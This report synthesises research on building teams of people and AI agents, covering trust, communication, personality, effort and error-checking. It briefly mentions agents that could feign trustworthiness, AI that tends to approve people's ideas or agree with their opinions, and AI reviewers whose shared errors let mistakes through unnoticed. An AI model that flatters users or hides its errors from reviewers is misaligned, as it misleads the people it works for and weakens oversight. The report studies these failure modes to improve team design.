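If the manager added a bonus to v(S) for teams with high trust, the algorithm would favour agents that seem trustworthy, whether or not they are. Georganta and Ulfert advise AI members to tell their teammates about their abilities, integrity and care for the team, but a bad agent could do this as easily as a good one. Georganta and Ulfert also recommend explanations that help people see when the AI is wrong, which would do more to match people's trust to how trustworthy the AI is.

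*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a robot that can't observe how much a person trusts it, so it estimates this from what the person does. The robot chooses actions to get the best result for the team, taking into account how those actions will change the person's trust. Sometimes that could mean reducing trust, for example before a task that the robot is likely to fail.

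*When To Seek Help* (2024) tested a similar method with a robot that collected objects and could ask a human supervisor for help. Most supervisors were more likely to step in when their trust was low, especially on complex tasks. The team did better when the robot accounted for trust than when it followed the best plan that ignored trust.

The manager's value function could use the same idea:

v(Ana and M) = value of the finished work − cost of checking − cost of errors that get through

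The function has no separate term for trust. Trust affects the value through what Ana checks and accepts, so the value is higher when she relies on M in the right places.

To estimate how often Ana and Ben misjudge M's answers, the manager could give them a set of answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones each accepts. Suppose M is right 80% of the time. Ana accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while Ben accepts 78% of both. Each accepts 78 answers in 100, so they might score the same on a questionnaire about trust. But Ana accepts 6 wrong answers and Ben accepts almost 16. Ben also rejects about 18 correct answers, compared with Ana's 8.

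The manager can plant errors in this trial, so it can measure Ana's and Ben's judgement even if M behaves unusually well in tests. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than M's own, and the manager would have to repeat the trial for each new version of M and each new kind of task.

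## Do communication and shared understanding help in the same way?

Ana can judge M's answers better if she knows which tasks it does well, and she learns much of this by working and talking with it. Human colleagues learn each other's strengths in the same way. But people also talk to build rapport and settle disagreements, and an AI member may need neither. A value function built for human teams might therefore reward talk that doesn't help a mixed team.

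### What talk does for a human team

Psychologists explain the benefits of talk with several ideas:

- Shared mental model: an understanding of the task and of one another that lets members anticipate what comes next. If Ana and Ben both know that the client reads the forecast first, Ben can send her those figures before she asks.
- Transactive memory: members' shared knowledge of who knows what. Ana doesn't have to learn tax law if she knows that Cai has, and if Cai knows that the others rely on her for it.
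- Psychological safety: a shared belief that members can take risks with each other, such as admitting an error or suggesting an untested idea.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, cite a meta-analysis by LePine and colleagues for the general finding that communication predicts team performance, more strongly for some tasks and teams than others. They also point out that communication has a drawback, because attention given to relationships can't go to the task.

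More communication does not always help a team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which teams of three fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot agrees on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer tells both whether the picture is good. In one experiment with 20 teams, those that sent more messages tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.34), although with so few teams this could be due to chance.

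Teams scored higher when observers rated their communication well, meaning that clear information reached the right person in time. The observers gave each rating after the team had photographed the target, so a good photo may have influenced the rating. In an earlier experiment, teams also did better when messages were read sooner after being sent. Cooke and colleagues conclude that interaction matters more than what members know, since members can have all the right knowledge and still fail to share it.

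### A randomised comparison of human and AI partners

Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones in a shared workspace. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the software prompted it every 10 seconds to decide whether to act. It could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement. Nobody told the participants what their partner was, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner realized it was an AI.

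The teams made 11,024 advertisements.

| Measure | Two people | One person and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Share of the text that a person's partner wrote | 50% | 58% |

People paired with an AI each produced 50% more than people paired with another person, but a pair of people produced more in total than a person and an AI did. A manager with two analysts and two AI agents would therefore get more advertisements from two mixed pairs, about 11.6 in total, than from pairing the analysts with each other.

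The experiment doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because nobody worked alone. If one person alone could also have made 5.8 advertisements, the AI added nothing to the quantity, and the difference came from two people slowing each other down. In human pairs, both people also had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, which probably took extra time.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the quality of the advertisements from 1 to 7. Advertisements from mixed teams scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 lower for pictures. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Each extra point for text went with about 3.5% more clicks.

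The mixed teams' advertisements were also more alike. To measure this, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far it was from the average for its kind of team. This similarity may not matter to a company that wants one good advertisement, but a company that wants 20 different ideas to test would get less from 20 mixed teams than the average quality of their advertisements suggests.

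The experiment took place in October 2024 and used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. Newer agents may be better at choosing pictures. The results on how people treated their partner may hold for longer, although those could also change as people get used to working with AI.

### Does friendly talk help when the partner is an AI?

People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. They gave instructions instead of doing the writing themselves. One typical message was "I'll work on the headline and you handle the image." People in human pairs also wrote things like "Sorry for the delay! Had to grab coffee".

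A language model sorted the messages into categories. Ju and Aral call messages about the content or the process task-oriented, and social or emotional messages interpersonal. With an AI partner, the share of task-oriented messages was 9 percentage points higher and the share of interpersonal ones was 11 points lower.

The table shows how results differed between people whose share of each kind of message was 10 percentage points apart. Each figure for AI partners is the sum of two of the paper's estimates.

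| 10 points more | Advertisements, human partner | Advertisements, AI partner | Text rating, human partner | Text rating, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal messages | +0.42 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Task-oriented messages | −0.42 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Friendly talk went with clearly higher productivity between people, but with lower ratings for both text and pictures when the partner was an AI. Ju and Aral also describe people who chatted more with the AI as less productive, but that difference is tiny. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the productivity difference could easily be due to chance, while the lower ratings probably are not.

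None of this shows that friendly talk makes work better or worse. The researchers randomised the type of partner, so the AI did cause people to send more messages and make fewer edits, but they did not randomise how people talked. Two people who are working fast may have time to chat, so productivity could lead to friendly talk rather than the reverse. Someone whose AI partner keeps producing bad pictures may write an annoyed message, which the language model would probably label emotional and therefore interpersonal. Ju and Aral acknowledge that these analyses are correlational, although they write in their summary that task-oriented communication "produced" better results. Researchers could settle the question by asking a random half of the participants to chat with the AI as they would with a colleague.

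In the estimates, communication style had no clear relationship with how varied the advertisements were in either kind of team, so there is no sign that giving more instructions would make a mixed team's work more varied. This finding is weaker than the summary's other claim, that task-oriented teams avoided producing similar advertisements.

### Earlier experiments, and what the AI was

Older experiments seem to disagree about whether AI members harm teamwork, partly because the "AI" was something different in each.

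In *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), the AI teammate was a program that had taught itself to play a game called NeoCITIES. Three players run a town's police, fire and hazardous materials services and must send the right vehicles to each emergency, often in a particular order. The program had practised the game 200,000 times in all three roles, but it could not read or write messages. The researchers compared ten teams of each type, from three people to three copies of the program.

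The teams of three AI programs did best and the teams of three people did worst. Mixed teams scored 17% below the all-AI teams and about twice as high as the all-human teams. The review by Schmutz and colleagues reports that the mixed teams did worst, but the original paper contradicts this. The mistake matters because the review uses this study as evidence that AI members hold teams back.

After the game, the players answered questions about how well their team understood the task and one another. All-human teams averaged 74.8 out of 100, while teams with one AI averaged 43.8 and teams with two averaged 43.0. The all-human teams reported the most shared understanding but had the lowest scores in the game.

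The program played the game much better than the people did, and it also lowered the ratings, since one of the questions asked whether teammates were good listeners. The results therefore don't show that shared understanding harms performance. To test whether it helps, the researchers would have to compare mixed teams whose members understood each other well with mixed teams whose members did not. Schmutz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no study had yet shown a quantitative link between shared mental models and performance in mixed teams.

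A more useful comparison in the experiment is between teams of two people and one program, where the people could chat with each other, and teams of one person and two programs, where the person had nobody to talk to. Their scores were only 0.3% apart. The second program may have made up for the missing chat, but players could also follow each other's vehicles on a shared map, and a team may need to say much less when everyone can see the state of the work.

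#### When the AI is a person

In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick and colleagues studied 46 all-human teams. In two conditions, they told participants that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. Participants who believed this said in interviews that the AI was hard to communicate with and made a shared understanding harder to build. Since there was no AI, these complaints must have come at least partly from their expectations.

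The interviews don't show whether the teams also did worse, but one of the drone experiments offers a test. A person in another room always played the pilot, and Cooke and colleagues told half of the 20 teams that the pilot was a computer. The two groups had almost the same average score (256 and 259) and sent about the same number of messages per mission (109 and 102). Observers' ratings of their communication didn't differ either. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the label "AI" seems to change how people describe their teamwork more than it changes their results, much as it did in Georganta and Ulfert's experiments on trust.

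### Information that nobody asked for

A team member can push information, by sending it unasked, or pull it, by requesting it. A pilot who has to ask for every target loses time. To push well, the navigator has to anticipate what the pilot will need, so pushing is also a practical test of a shared mental model. The National Academies committee also points out that it isn't enough for some members to have a piece of information if the one who needs it doesn't.

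Demir and colleagues compared human drone teams with teams that had a synthetic pilot. The teams with the synthetic pilot pushed less information (offered it without being asked) and pulled less (asked for it), and they performed worse. Across both kinds of team, pushing was more strongly linked to good performance than pulling was. Schmutz and colleagues describe another study by Demir in which mixed drone teams coordinated and performed worse than both expert and novice human teams.

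The synthetic pilot that Cooke and colleagues describe was a computer model of human thinking, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates, it averaged 889 points, while human pilots averaged 767 in one of the experiments with people. The researchers still predicted that it would do better independently than as a team player, with poor timing and little ability to adapt to different teammates. A manager who chose it for its individual score would have missed this risk.

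Today's language models understand and write messages far better than that pilot did, so we can infer little from the old results about whether M can communicate. The lesson about what to communicate is more likely to still hold. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) treats anticipating what others need as the core of effective communication in such teams. People can also learn to do this with a machine. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, described in the Schmutz review, coordination training improved the performance of mixed teams, especially the weaker ones.

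An AI member can also push too much information, like the agent at the technology company whose comments on old drafts interrupted many developers. Suppose a warning from M saves someone 10 minutes if they need it and takes each recipient 1 minute to read. If M sends it only to Ana, it is worth sending when there is more than a 10% chance that she needs it. If M sends it to all four analysts and at most one of them could need it, the chance that one does has to be above 40%. An agent that can identify whose job a warning concerns can therefore usefully send warnings much more often.

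### Who knows what, when one member keeps changing

A short list of who knows what, such as "Ben knows statistics and Cai knows tax law", often helps a human team a lot. Such a list describes M less well, because M has some knowledge of almost every subject, its abilities are uneven, and an update can change them.

The invented example below shows what this does to a team that handles 100 items a week. The columns give the share of items each member gets right.

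| Kind of item | Items | Ben | M before an update | M after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Tables | 30 | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| Charts | 20 | 85% | 60% | 95% |

Before the update, M would get 86.5 items right if it did everything. A team that knows M is bad at charts gives those to Ben and gets 91.5 right. The update raises M's score working alone to 87.5, so the supplier can truthfully call it an improvement. But if the team keeps dividing the work the same way, its score falls to 85.5. The team would now score higher by giving everything to M, and higher still (92) by giving Ben the tables instead of the charts.

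Transactive memory therefore needs a separate entry for M on each kind of task, and the team has to revise these entries after an update.

People seem to learn what an AI partner is good at as they work with it. In Ju and Aral's experiment, after people praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise between people had no significant effect of this kind. People who handed more of the writing to the AI also got better ratings for their text, but not clearly better ratings for their pictures, which fits GPT-4o's strengths. The experiment used single sessions with one version of a model, so it couldn't show what happens when what people have learned about a model goes out of date.

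Transactive memory also requires the AI to keep track of what its human teammates know. If M has no record that Cai handles tax law, it may answer a tax question itself. An agent that keeps no memory between projects has to learn this again each time. If each analyst uses a separate copy of M, what one copy learns about the team may never reach the others.

People may also want help of this kind. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* asked people to imagine working with an AI and varied what the AI shared with them. Features that added to the team's memory or its awareness of the situation most improved how well people expected the team to understand each other. Much of the effect depended on whether they liked the AI as a teammate, and opinions about an imagined AI may not hold for a real one.

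Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, studied what happens to transactive memory when an AI joins an existing team. Sixty-three teams solved problems and came up with creative ideas, first on their own and then in two rounds with Vero, a supposed AI played by a person following a script. Vero helped with the task in some teams, supported the teamwork in others, and did both in the rest. What people expected of an AI teammate influenced how they came to see its place in the team. They didn't object to an AI that supported the teamwork, as long as it also did some of the work. An agent whose only job is to encourage the others may therefore be hard to place in a team, although the students who worked with the supportive version of Alex Ivy did warm to their teams over five weeks.

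### Which communication terms should the value function keep?

A manager who starts from a value function for people could change it like this:

| Term | Between two people | Between a person and an AI member |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering information that others need | Keep | Keep, minus the cost of interruptions |
| Knowing who is good at what | Keep | Keep, for each kind of task and each model version |
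| Anticipating each other's actions | Keep | Keep, but measure it from behaviour |
| Friendly talk | Keep | Drop |
| Psychological safety | Keep | Drop |
| Number of messages | Drop | Drop |

The case for dropping friendly talk with an AI is that it takes time and nobody has shown a benefit. Ju and Aral's results don't yet justify subtracting points for it, because the drop in quality could have caused the annoyed messages instead of the other way round. The evidence isn't strong enough to reverse the sign of any of the terms.

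Psychological safety still matters between the people. Ana may find it easier to ask M a basic question than to ask Ben, since M won't think less of her. But she also has to be willing to tell Ben that she let one of M's errors through, which could be harder if M keeps a record that her employer can read. The manager has to test whether M reports its own errors, since making M feel safe is not a sensible way to get it to do so.

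The number of messages is a poor measure of communication cost in any team. If the manager used message counts to fill in the links in a network of candidates, people with an AI partner would appear to have a high communication cost. In Ju and Aral's experiment, these people sent the most messages but also produced the most per person.

Any bonus for friendly talk should go only to pairs of people. A team of two analysts and two agents has six pairs, but only one is a pair of people. A formula that gives every pair the bonus would count it six times instead of once, making teams with many agents look better than they are.

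Even that one bonus is uncertain. Ju and Aral's mixed teams had only one person each, so their experiment can't show whether Ana and Ben would keep talking to each other once both could ask M. If they stopped, they might lose track of what each other knows, and the manager would have to subtract that loss from whatever M adds.

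## Do skill, personality and effort predict the results of mixed teams?

Average ability is the best-supported predictor of how human teams perform, so a value function built for people gives a higher value to teams with more able members. Applied to mixed teams, it would raise a team's value when an average analyst is replaced with an AI agent that does the same work better. In a video game experiment, however, a similar replacement made teams worse.

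### A better player in a worse team

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied teams playing Dash and Dine, a game in which players collect ingredients from a table to complete a recipe. The researchers first measured each person's skill over four one-minute rounds played alone, then formed 110 teams of two, with two teams sharing each screen. After six rounds, they replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in computer player, and every team played six more rounds. Kogut described the results in an interview with Harvard Business Review (2024).

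Playing alone, the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people did better. Adding individual scores gives 13.9 for an average person with the computer player, 9% more than the 12.8 for two average people. But in the first round after the computer player replaced one person, the mixed teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. They collected about 4% fewer in the next four rounds and the same number in the last, so they gained nothing from having the better player.

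Part of the problem was coordination. According to Columbia Business School, people in teams with a computer player were worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more. They also reported less trust and less effort, even though the whole team earned a bonus if it did well, and 84% preferred a human teammate. These causes are hard to separate, because someone who keeps bumping into a teammate will collect less even when trying hard.

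The losses were largest in teams with low or medium skill. The most skilled players' teams collected slightly more after the computer player joined. Kogut advises companies to introduce AI to their most skilled workers first. The computer player's value therefore depended on its partner, and a formula that adds up skill scores can't represent that.

The all-human team on the same screen also did worse in the first round after the change, and its performance dropped as much as the mixed team's. An algorithm that values each team separately would miss this.

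Some of the drop might have happened with any new teammate, since the comparison was with teams that hadn't changed. To account for this, the researchers planned to give a third of the teams a new human player instead (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019, *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*). Kogut told the magazine that only the computer player disrupted the neighbouring team, but he gave no figure for how much a new human player disrupted the team they joined.

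The computer player is also very different from an agent like M. It came with a game that was already on sale in 2019, and it couldn't tell a teammate which ingredient it was going for or change its plan when asked. M can do both, so the collisions are weak evidence of how Ana and M would coordinate on a report. The fall in effort is more likely to happen with M too, because it depends on how people react to working with a machine.

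### Do people try less hard with an AI colleague?

There is some evidence that they do with current AI. Fortune (2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which three groups of people checked the same document for errors. The researchers told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and the third that a named AI "employee" had. People who thought an AI employee had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable for mistakes, and were more likely to ask another colleague to review the work.

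The document was the same, so the label alone changed how well people checked it. Ana might therefore put in less effort if her manager introduces M as a colleague. Calling M a tool and making Ana responsible for its output could help. The manager should also consider people outside the pair. If Ana passes M's work to Ben for checking, the result may look good while Ben has less time for his own team.

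*Managing Automation in Teams* (Yildirim and Doğan, 2021) models a company deciding whether to replace an employee with a machine. The machine costs less and doesn't slack off when nobody is watching, but the company may still decide against it because of its indirect costs. Since machines don't slack off, a value function should apply its effort term only to the people, but let the size of that term depend on whether their teammates are people or AI.

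### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Generative AI gave much better results in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

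| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person alone (standard deviations) | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On this task, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, so AI could replace a colleague without lowering quality. When people had AI, adding a second person barely raised the average quality.

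Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%, at 15.0%, and the researchers see this as a sign of synergy between human teamwork and AI. But a pair uses two people's time. One person with AI had a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, so if two people worked separately with AI, the chance that at least one of them reached it would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%, assuming their results were independent. That is practically the same as the pair's chance, and the company would have two proposals instead of one.

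The company would still have to recognise the better proposal, and AI may not help with that. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, and those with AI about 37%. Choosing at random would give 20%. The researchers suggest that AI tends to approve of people's ideas, or that people think less deeply about ideas they didn't develop themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

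Less experienced people benefited too, unlike in the Super Mario experiment. Working alone with AI, people who rarely developed products improved by 0.32 standard deviations and those who did it regularly improved by 0.43. People also reported more enthusiasm, energy and excitement when they used AI.

The way people used the AI probably explains much of the contrast. GPT-4 answered only when asked, and the person decided what to do with the answer, while the computer player acted at the same time as everyone else and could get in their way. GPT-4 was closer to a tool than to a team member in the sense used here, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent acting on its own would help as much. The participants also worked together for only a day, and most of the pairs hardly knew each other. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and several of the company's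 employees are co-authors.

Poor coordination can make a team perform worse even when everyone is motivated. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions with simulated people and AI agents. Adding collaborators could lower performance when a team had no structure for coordinating its work. Results improved when the team had a shared memory and one participant had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams with three simulated people. Real people may respond differently, but the same members could contribute more under one set of working rules than another.

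### The four-member example with less effort

In the earlier example with two people, A and B, and two agents, M and N, the best division paired each person with an agent and was worth 19. Now suppose people try less hard with an agent, so that A with either agent is worth 8 instead of 10, and B with either agent is worth 7 instead of 9. The other values stay the same.

| Division | Original total | Total with less effort |
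|---|---|---|
| Two mixed pairs | 19 | 15 |
| A and B together, each agent alone | 18 | 18 |
| One mixed pair, the other two alone | 18 | 16 |
| Everyone alone | 17 | 17 |
| All four together | 17 | 17 |

The best choice is now to keep the two people together and let each agent work alone. An algorithm using the original values would still choose the two mixed pairs. Their predicted value would be 19, but their actual value would be 15, which is less than if everyone worked alone. Larger mixed teams might lose value too, but the best choice would stay the same, because no division that includes one was originally worth more than 17.

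The size of these reductions is plausible. In the Super Mario experiment, individual scores predicted a gain of 9%, but the mixed teams did 4% worse than human teams on average over the six rounds, which is about 12% below the prediction. A 12% loss would reduce the combined separate values of A and M from 9 to about 8, and those of B and M from 8 to about 7. An old game program can give only a rough idea of the loss with a current agent, but a much smaller loss would change the decision, because the two mixed pairs stop being the best choice once each is worth more than half a point less than the manager thought.

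The answer also depends on whose effort drops. If A is skilled enough to work with an agent at no loss and only B's pairs fall to 7, the manager could pair A with an agent and leave the others unpaired, which would be worth 18, the same as keeping A and B together.

The manager can get these numbers only by trying at least some of the mixed pairs, not by testing each candidate alone. The trials have to last until the first difficulties have passed. A trial that covered only the first round of the Super Mario experiment would have made the computer player look worse than it turned out to be.

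### Does an AI's personality affect the team?

Human teams with higher average conscientiousness tend to perform better. But in an experiment by Ju and Aral (2025), *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, AI agents instructed to be conscientious lowered their teams' performance on one measure, the quality of the text the teams wrote.

Ju and Aral used the same task as in their comparison of human and AI partners. They analysed 7,266 advertisements made by 1,258 people who each worked with a GPT-4o agent. They randomly set each of the Big Five traits to high or low in the agent's instructions, using neuroticism in place of its opposite, emotional stability. The people filled in a short questionnaire about their own personalities.

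In a version revised in April 2026, Ju and Aral report three pairings that lowered overall quality, which combines ratings of the text, the picture and how likely people were to click:

- extraverted people with a conscientious AI, the strongest effect in the study
- conscientious people with an agreeable AI
- neurotic people with a conscientious AI

Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 combinations, so for each measure of success, about one combination would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The first version of the paper reported a long list of helpful and harmful pairings, many of which could be due to chance. The revised version corrects for the number of combinations, which makes its shorter list more believable.

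The advice for managers is still confusing. In the revised paper, Ju and Aral conclude that pairing different traits worked better than pairing the same ones. But according to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), two of the three best pairings matched the same trait: extraverted people with extraverted AI, and conscientious people with conscientious AI.

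Ju and Aral also founded Pairium AI, which develops personalised AI, so they would benefit if businesses believed that pairing matters. They did register their plans in advance, which limits how freely they could choose what to report. They recommend repeating the study with a few pairings chosen beforehand, and it would be best if researchers with no stake in the company did this.

#### Is a prompted style a trait?

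Ju and Aral state that their instructions "induce behavioral styles rather than latent psychological traits". A conscientious person tends to be careful in many kinds of work over many years, and probably helps a team by working harder and checking more. Ju and Aral had no comparable record of the agents' behavior. They checked that the instructions had worked by looking at the agents' messages, where the main sign of conscientiousness was a longer first message.

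On these measures, agents with the high and low versions of a trait were only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen agent with the high version would outscore one with the low version 53% to 55% of the time. The agents pushed back against their partners in under 1% of messages, so even the "disagreeable" ones almost always went along with what people wanted. The experiment therefore can't show how a team would do with an agent that argues.

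Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, made the contrast much stronger. They placed 905 people in groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion, without telling them that some groups included AI. Some AI teammates encouraged their group and looked for agreement, while others questioned and challenged it. The challenging style lowered people's psychological safety and the quality of discussion. The supportive style improved the discussion but did not affect safety.

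The way M writes can therefore affect how safe Ana and Ben feel about speaking up. But most participants had trouble telling that their teammates were AI, and people who know M's objections come from its instructions may mind them less.

Personality is better treated as one of M's settings than as a quality that makes M a stronger candidate, because the manager can rewrite M's style in a minute and a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. A style can still reasonably be called a trait if it predicts what an agent will do, whatever causes it. The value function could keep its personality terms for the people and give M no bonus for conscientiousness. If the manager wants to adjust M's style, the people who will work with M should try out the options.

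A shared agent may not suit everyone. If Ana is extraverted and Ben is conscientious, the style that helps one could hurt the other. Ju and Aral studied only pairs, so they couldn't test whether one style works for a whole team or each person needs a separate version.

### Agents that leave people something to do

An agent can also score well by taking work away from its partner. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a game in which a person and an AI agent catch moving targets to earn points for their team. One agent, called Ignorant, tried to score as much as possible without considering what the person was doing. Four others used the same planning method with an extra rule, such as keeping to a different area or chasing targets that the person would probably leave.

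Ignorant scored the most points of any agent, but the people who played with it scored the fewest, so the team totals were close. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant did best, just ahead of teams with Omit, a more considerate agent. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance.

People had much clearer preferences. After playing with two agents, they chose the one they liked better. They chose Ignorant in only 20% of its comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when targets were plentiful, while they chose the most popular considerate agents in 67% and 68% of theirs. Neither the person's score nor the agent's helped predict the choice, but people preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. Mayer, Song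 and colleagues take this as evidence that people want to make a meaningful contribution.

Ignorant had the best individual score, but the team scores give a manager little reason to pick it, and people's preferences give a strong reason not to. If people also try harder with an agent that leaves them useful work, a considerate agent might do better over several months than it did in this game. The experiment was too short to test this.

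People's preferences are a less reliable guide when they favor an AI that agrees with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,000 participants that people preferred AI assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy. An agent that shares Ana's opinions may also share her mistakes, which would make it less useful to her. The manager could let Ana decide how she and M divide the work, but should test separately whether M corrects her when she is wrong.

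## Does choosing teams by optimisation make collaboration safer?

Optimisation makes collaboration safer only if the objective or the rules take safety into account. The team with the best average results may also be the one whose mistakes are hardest to catch. "Safer" here means that:

- fewer serious errors go undetected
- people can notice a bad action and stop it in time
- someone is answerable for what the team does

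A value function that counts finished reports or correct answers doesn't measure how serious the errors are or whether people can stop them. Suppose one team gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong by a few euros, and another gets only ten wrong but sends one of those payments to a fraudster. The second team would score higher despite making the more serious error. An agent that sends payments immediately will also get more done than one that waits an hour for approval, but it leaves nobody time to stop a bad payment. People can't count on an AI member to object to a mistake either, since the agents in Ju and Aral's personality experiment pushed back in under 1% of messages.

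### Choosing a reviewer

Suppose M answers yes-or-no questions about contracts and is wrong in 10% of cases. The manager can have Ben or a copy of M review the answers. The copy is also wrong in 10% of cases, and Ben in 20%, so an algorithm that adds up skill scores would choose the copy.

But an error goes undetected only if the reviewer makes it too. The formula for error correlation gives the share of cases in which M and the reviewer are both wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. If the copy's errors correlate with M's at 0.8, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 8.2% of cases. If Ben's errors correlate with M's at 0.1, both are wrong in 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 3.2% of cases.

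| Per 100 cases | Copy of M | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| M's errors that the reviewer misses | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| M's errors that the reviewer catches | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| M's correct answers that the reviewer disputes | 1.8 | 16.8 |

Ben disputes almost 24 answers in 100, compared with fewer than 4 for the copy, and someone has to settle each dispute. Leaving aside the cost of his time, he is the better choice if an undetected error costs more than four times as much as settling a dispute, as a serious error usually will.

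Ben's advantage over the copy also depends on him doing the checking. Whenever he accepts an answer without looking, M's full error rate of 10% applies. If he does this about 74% of the time, 8.2% of all cases are wrong and undetected, and his advantage is gone. This can happen even if he is careful. If M produces 200 answers a day and Ben has time to check 50, 75% go unchecked.

The correlation of 0.8 is plausible for copies, since copies of Claude Opus 5.5 made most of their errors together in the Hanabi test. The correlation of 0.1 for Ben is more optimistic, because Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between people and models. At 0.41, Ben would miss errors in 6.9% of cases, and he would lose his advantage if he accepted only about 42% of answers unchecked.

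### Would a different company's model be a better reviewer?

Another company's model would be as fast as a copy of M and might make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families make different mistakes, using 15 openly available models that judged whether statements were true. They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But two models from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another kind of probe, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

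The correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, which choosing models from different families doesn't reduce. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so the manager would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made each model. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so the results may differ for an agent like M.

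*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, which may have just been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

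Adding many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The models shared errors, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, a manager who treated a unanimous vote as proof would be far too confident.

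People who work independently can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in the failures. So even two human reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors.

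A missed error can also grow as work moves from one agent to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If the manager has only one good reviewer, it probably makes sense for that person to check the plan before the other agents act on it.

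### Errors that leave no record

A team's records don't include undetected errors. In the reviewer example, Ben catches 6.8 of M's errors per 100 cases and the copy catches 1.8. If the manager's data include only the errors someone caught, the team with Ben appears to make almost four times as many errors as the team with the copy. An algorithm that learns from those data will choose the copy, even if the manager has set it to minimise errors.

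To correct this, someone has to recheck a random sample of the answers that both members accepted. In 200 such answers from each team, a reliable auditor would expect to find about 17 errors from the team with the copy and about 8 from the team with Ben. The manager would therefore need 400 answers checked to compare just two teams.

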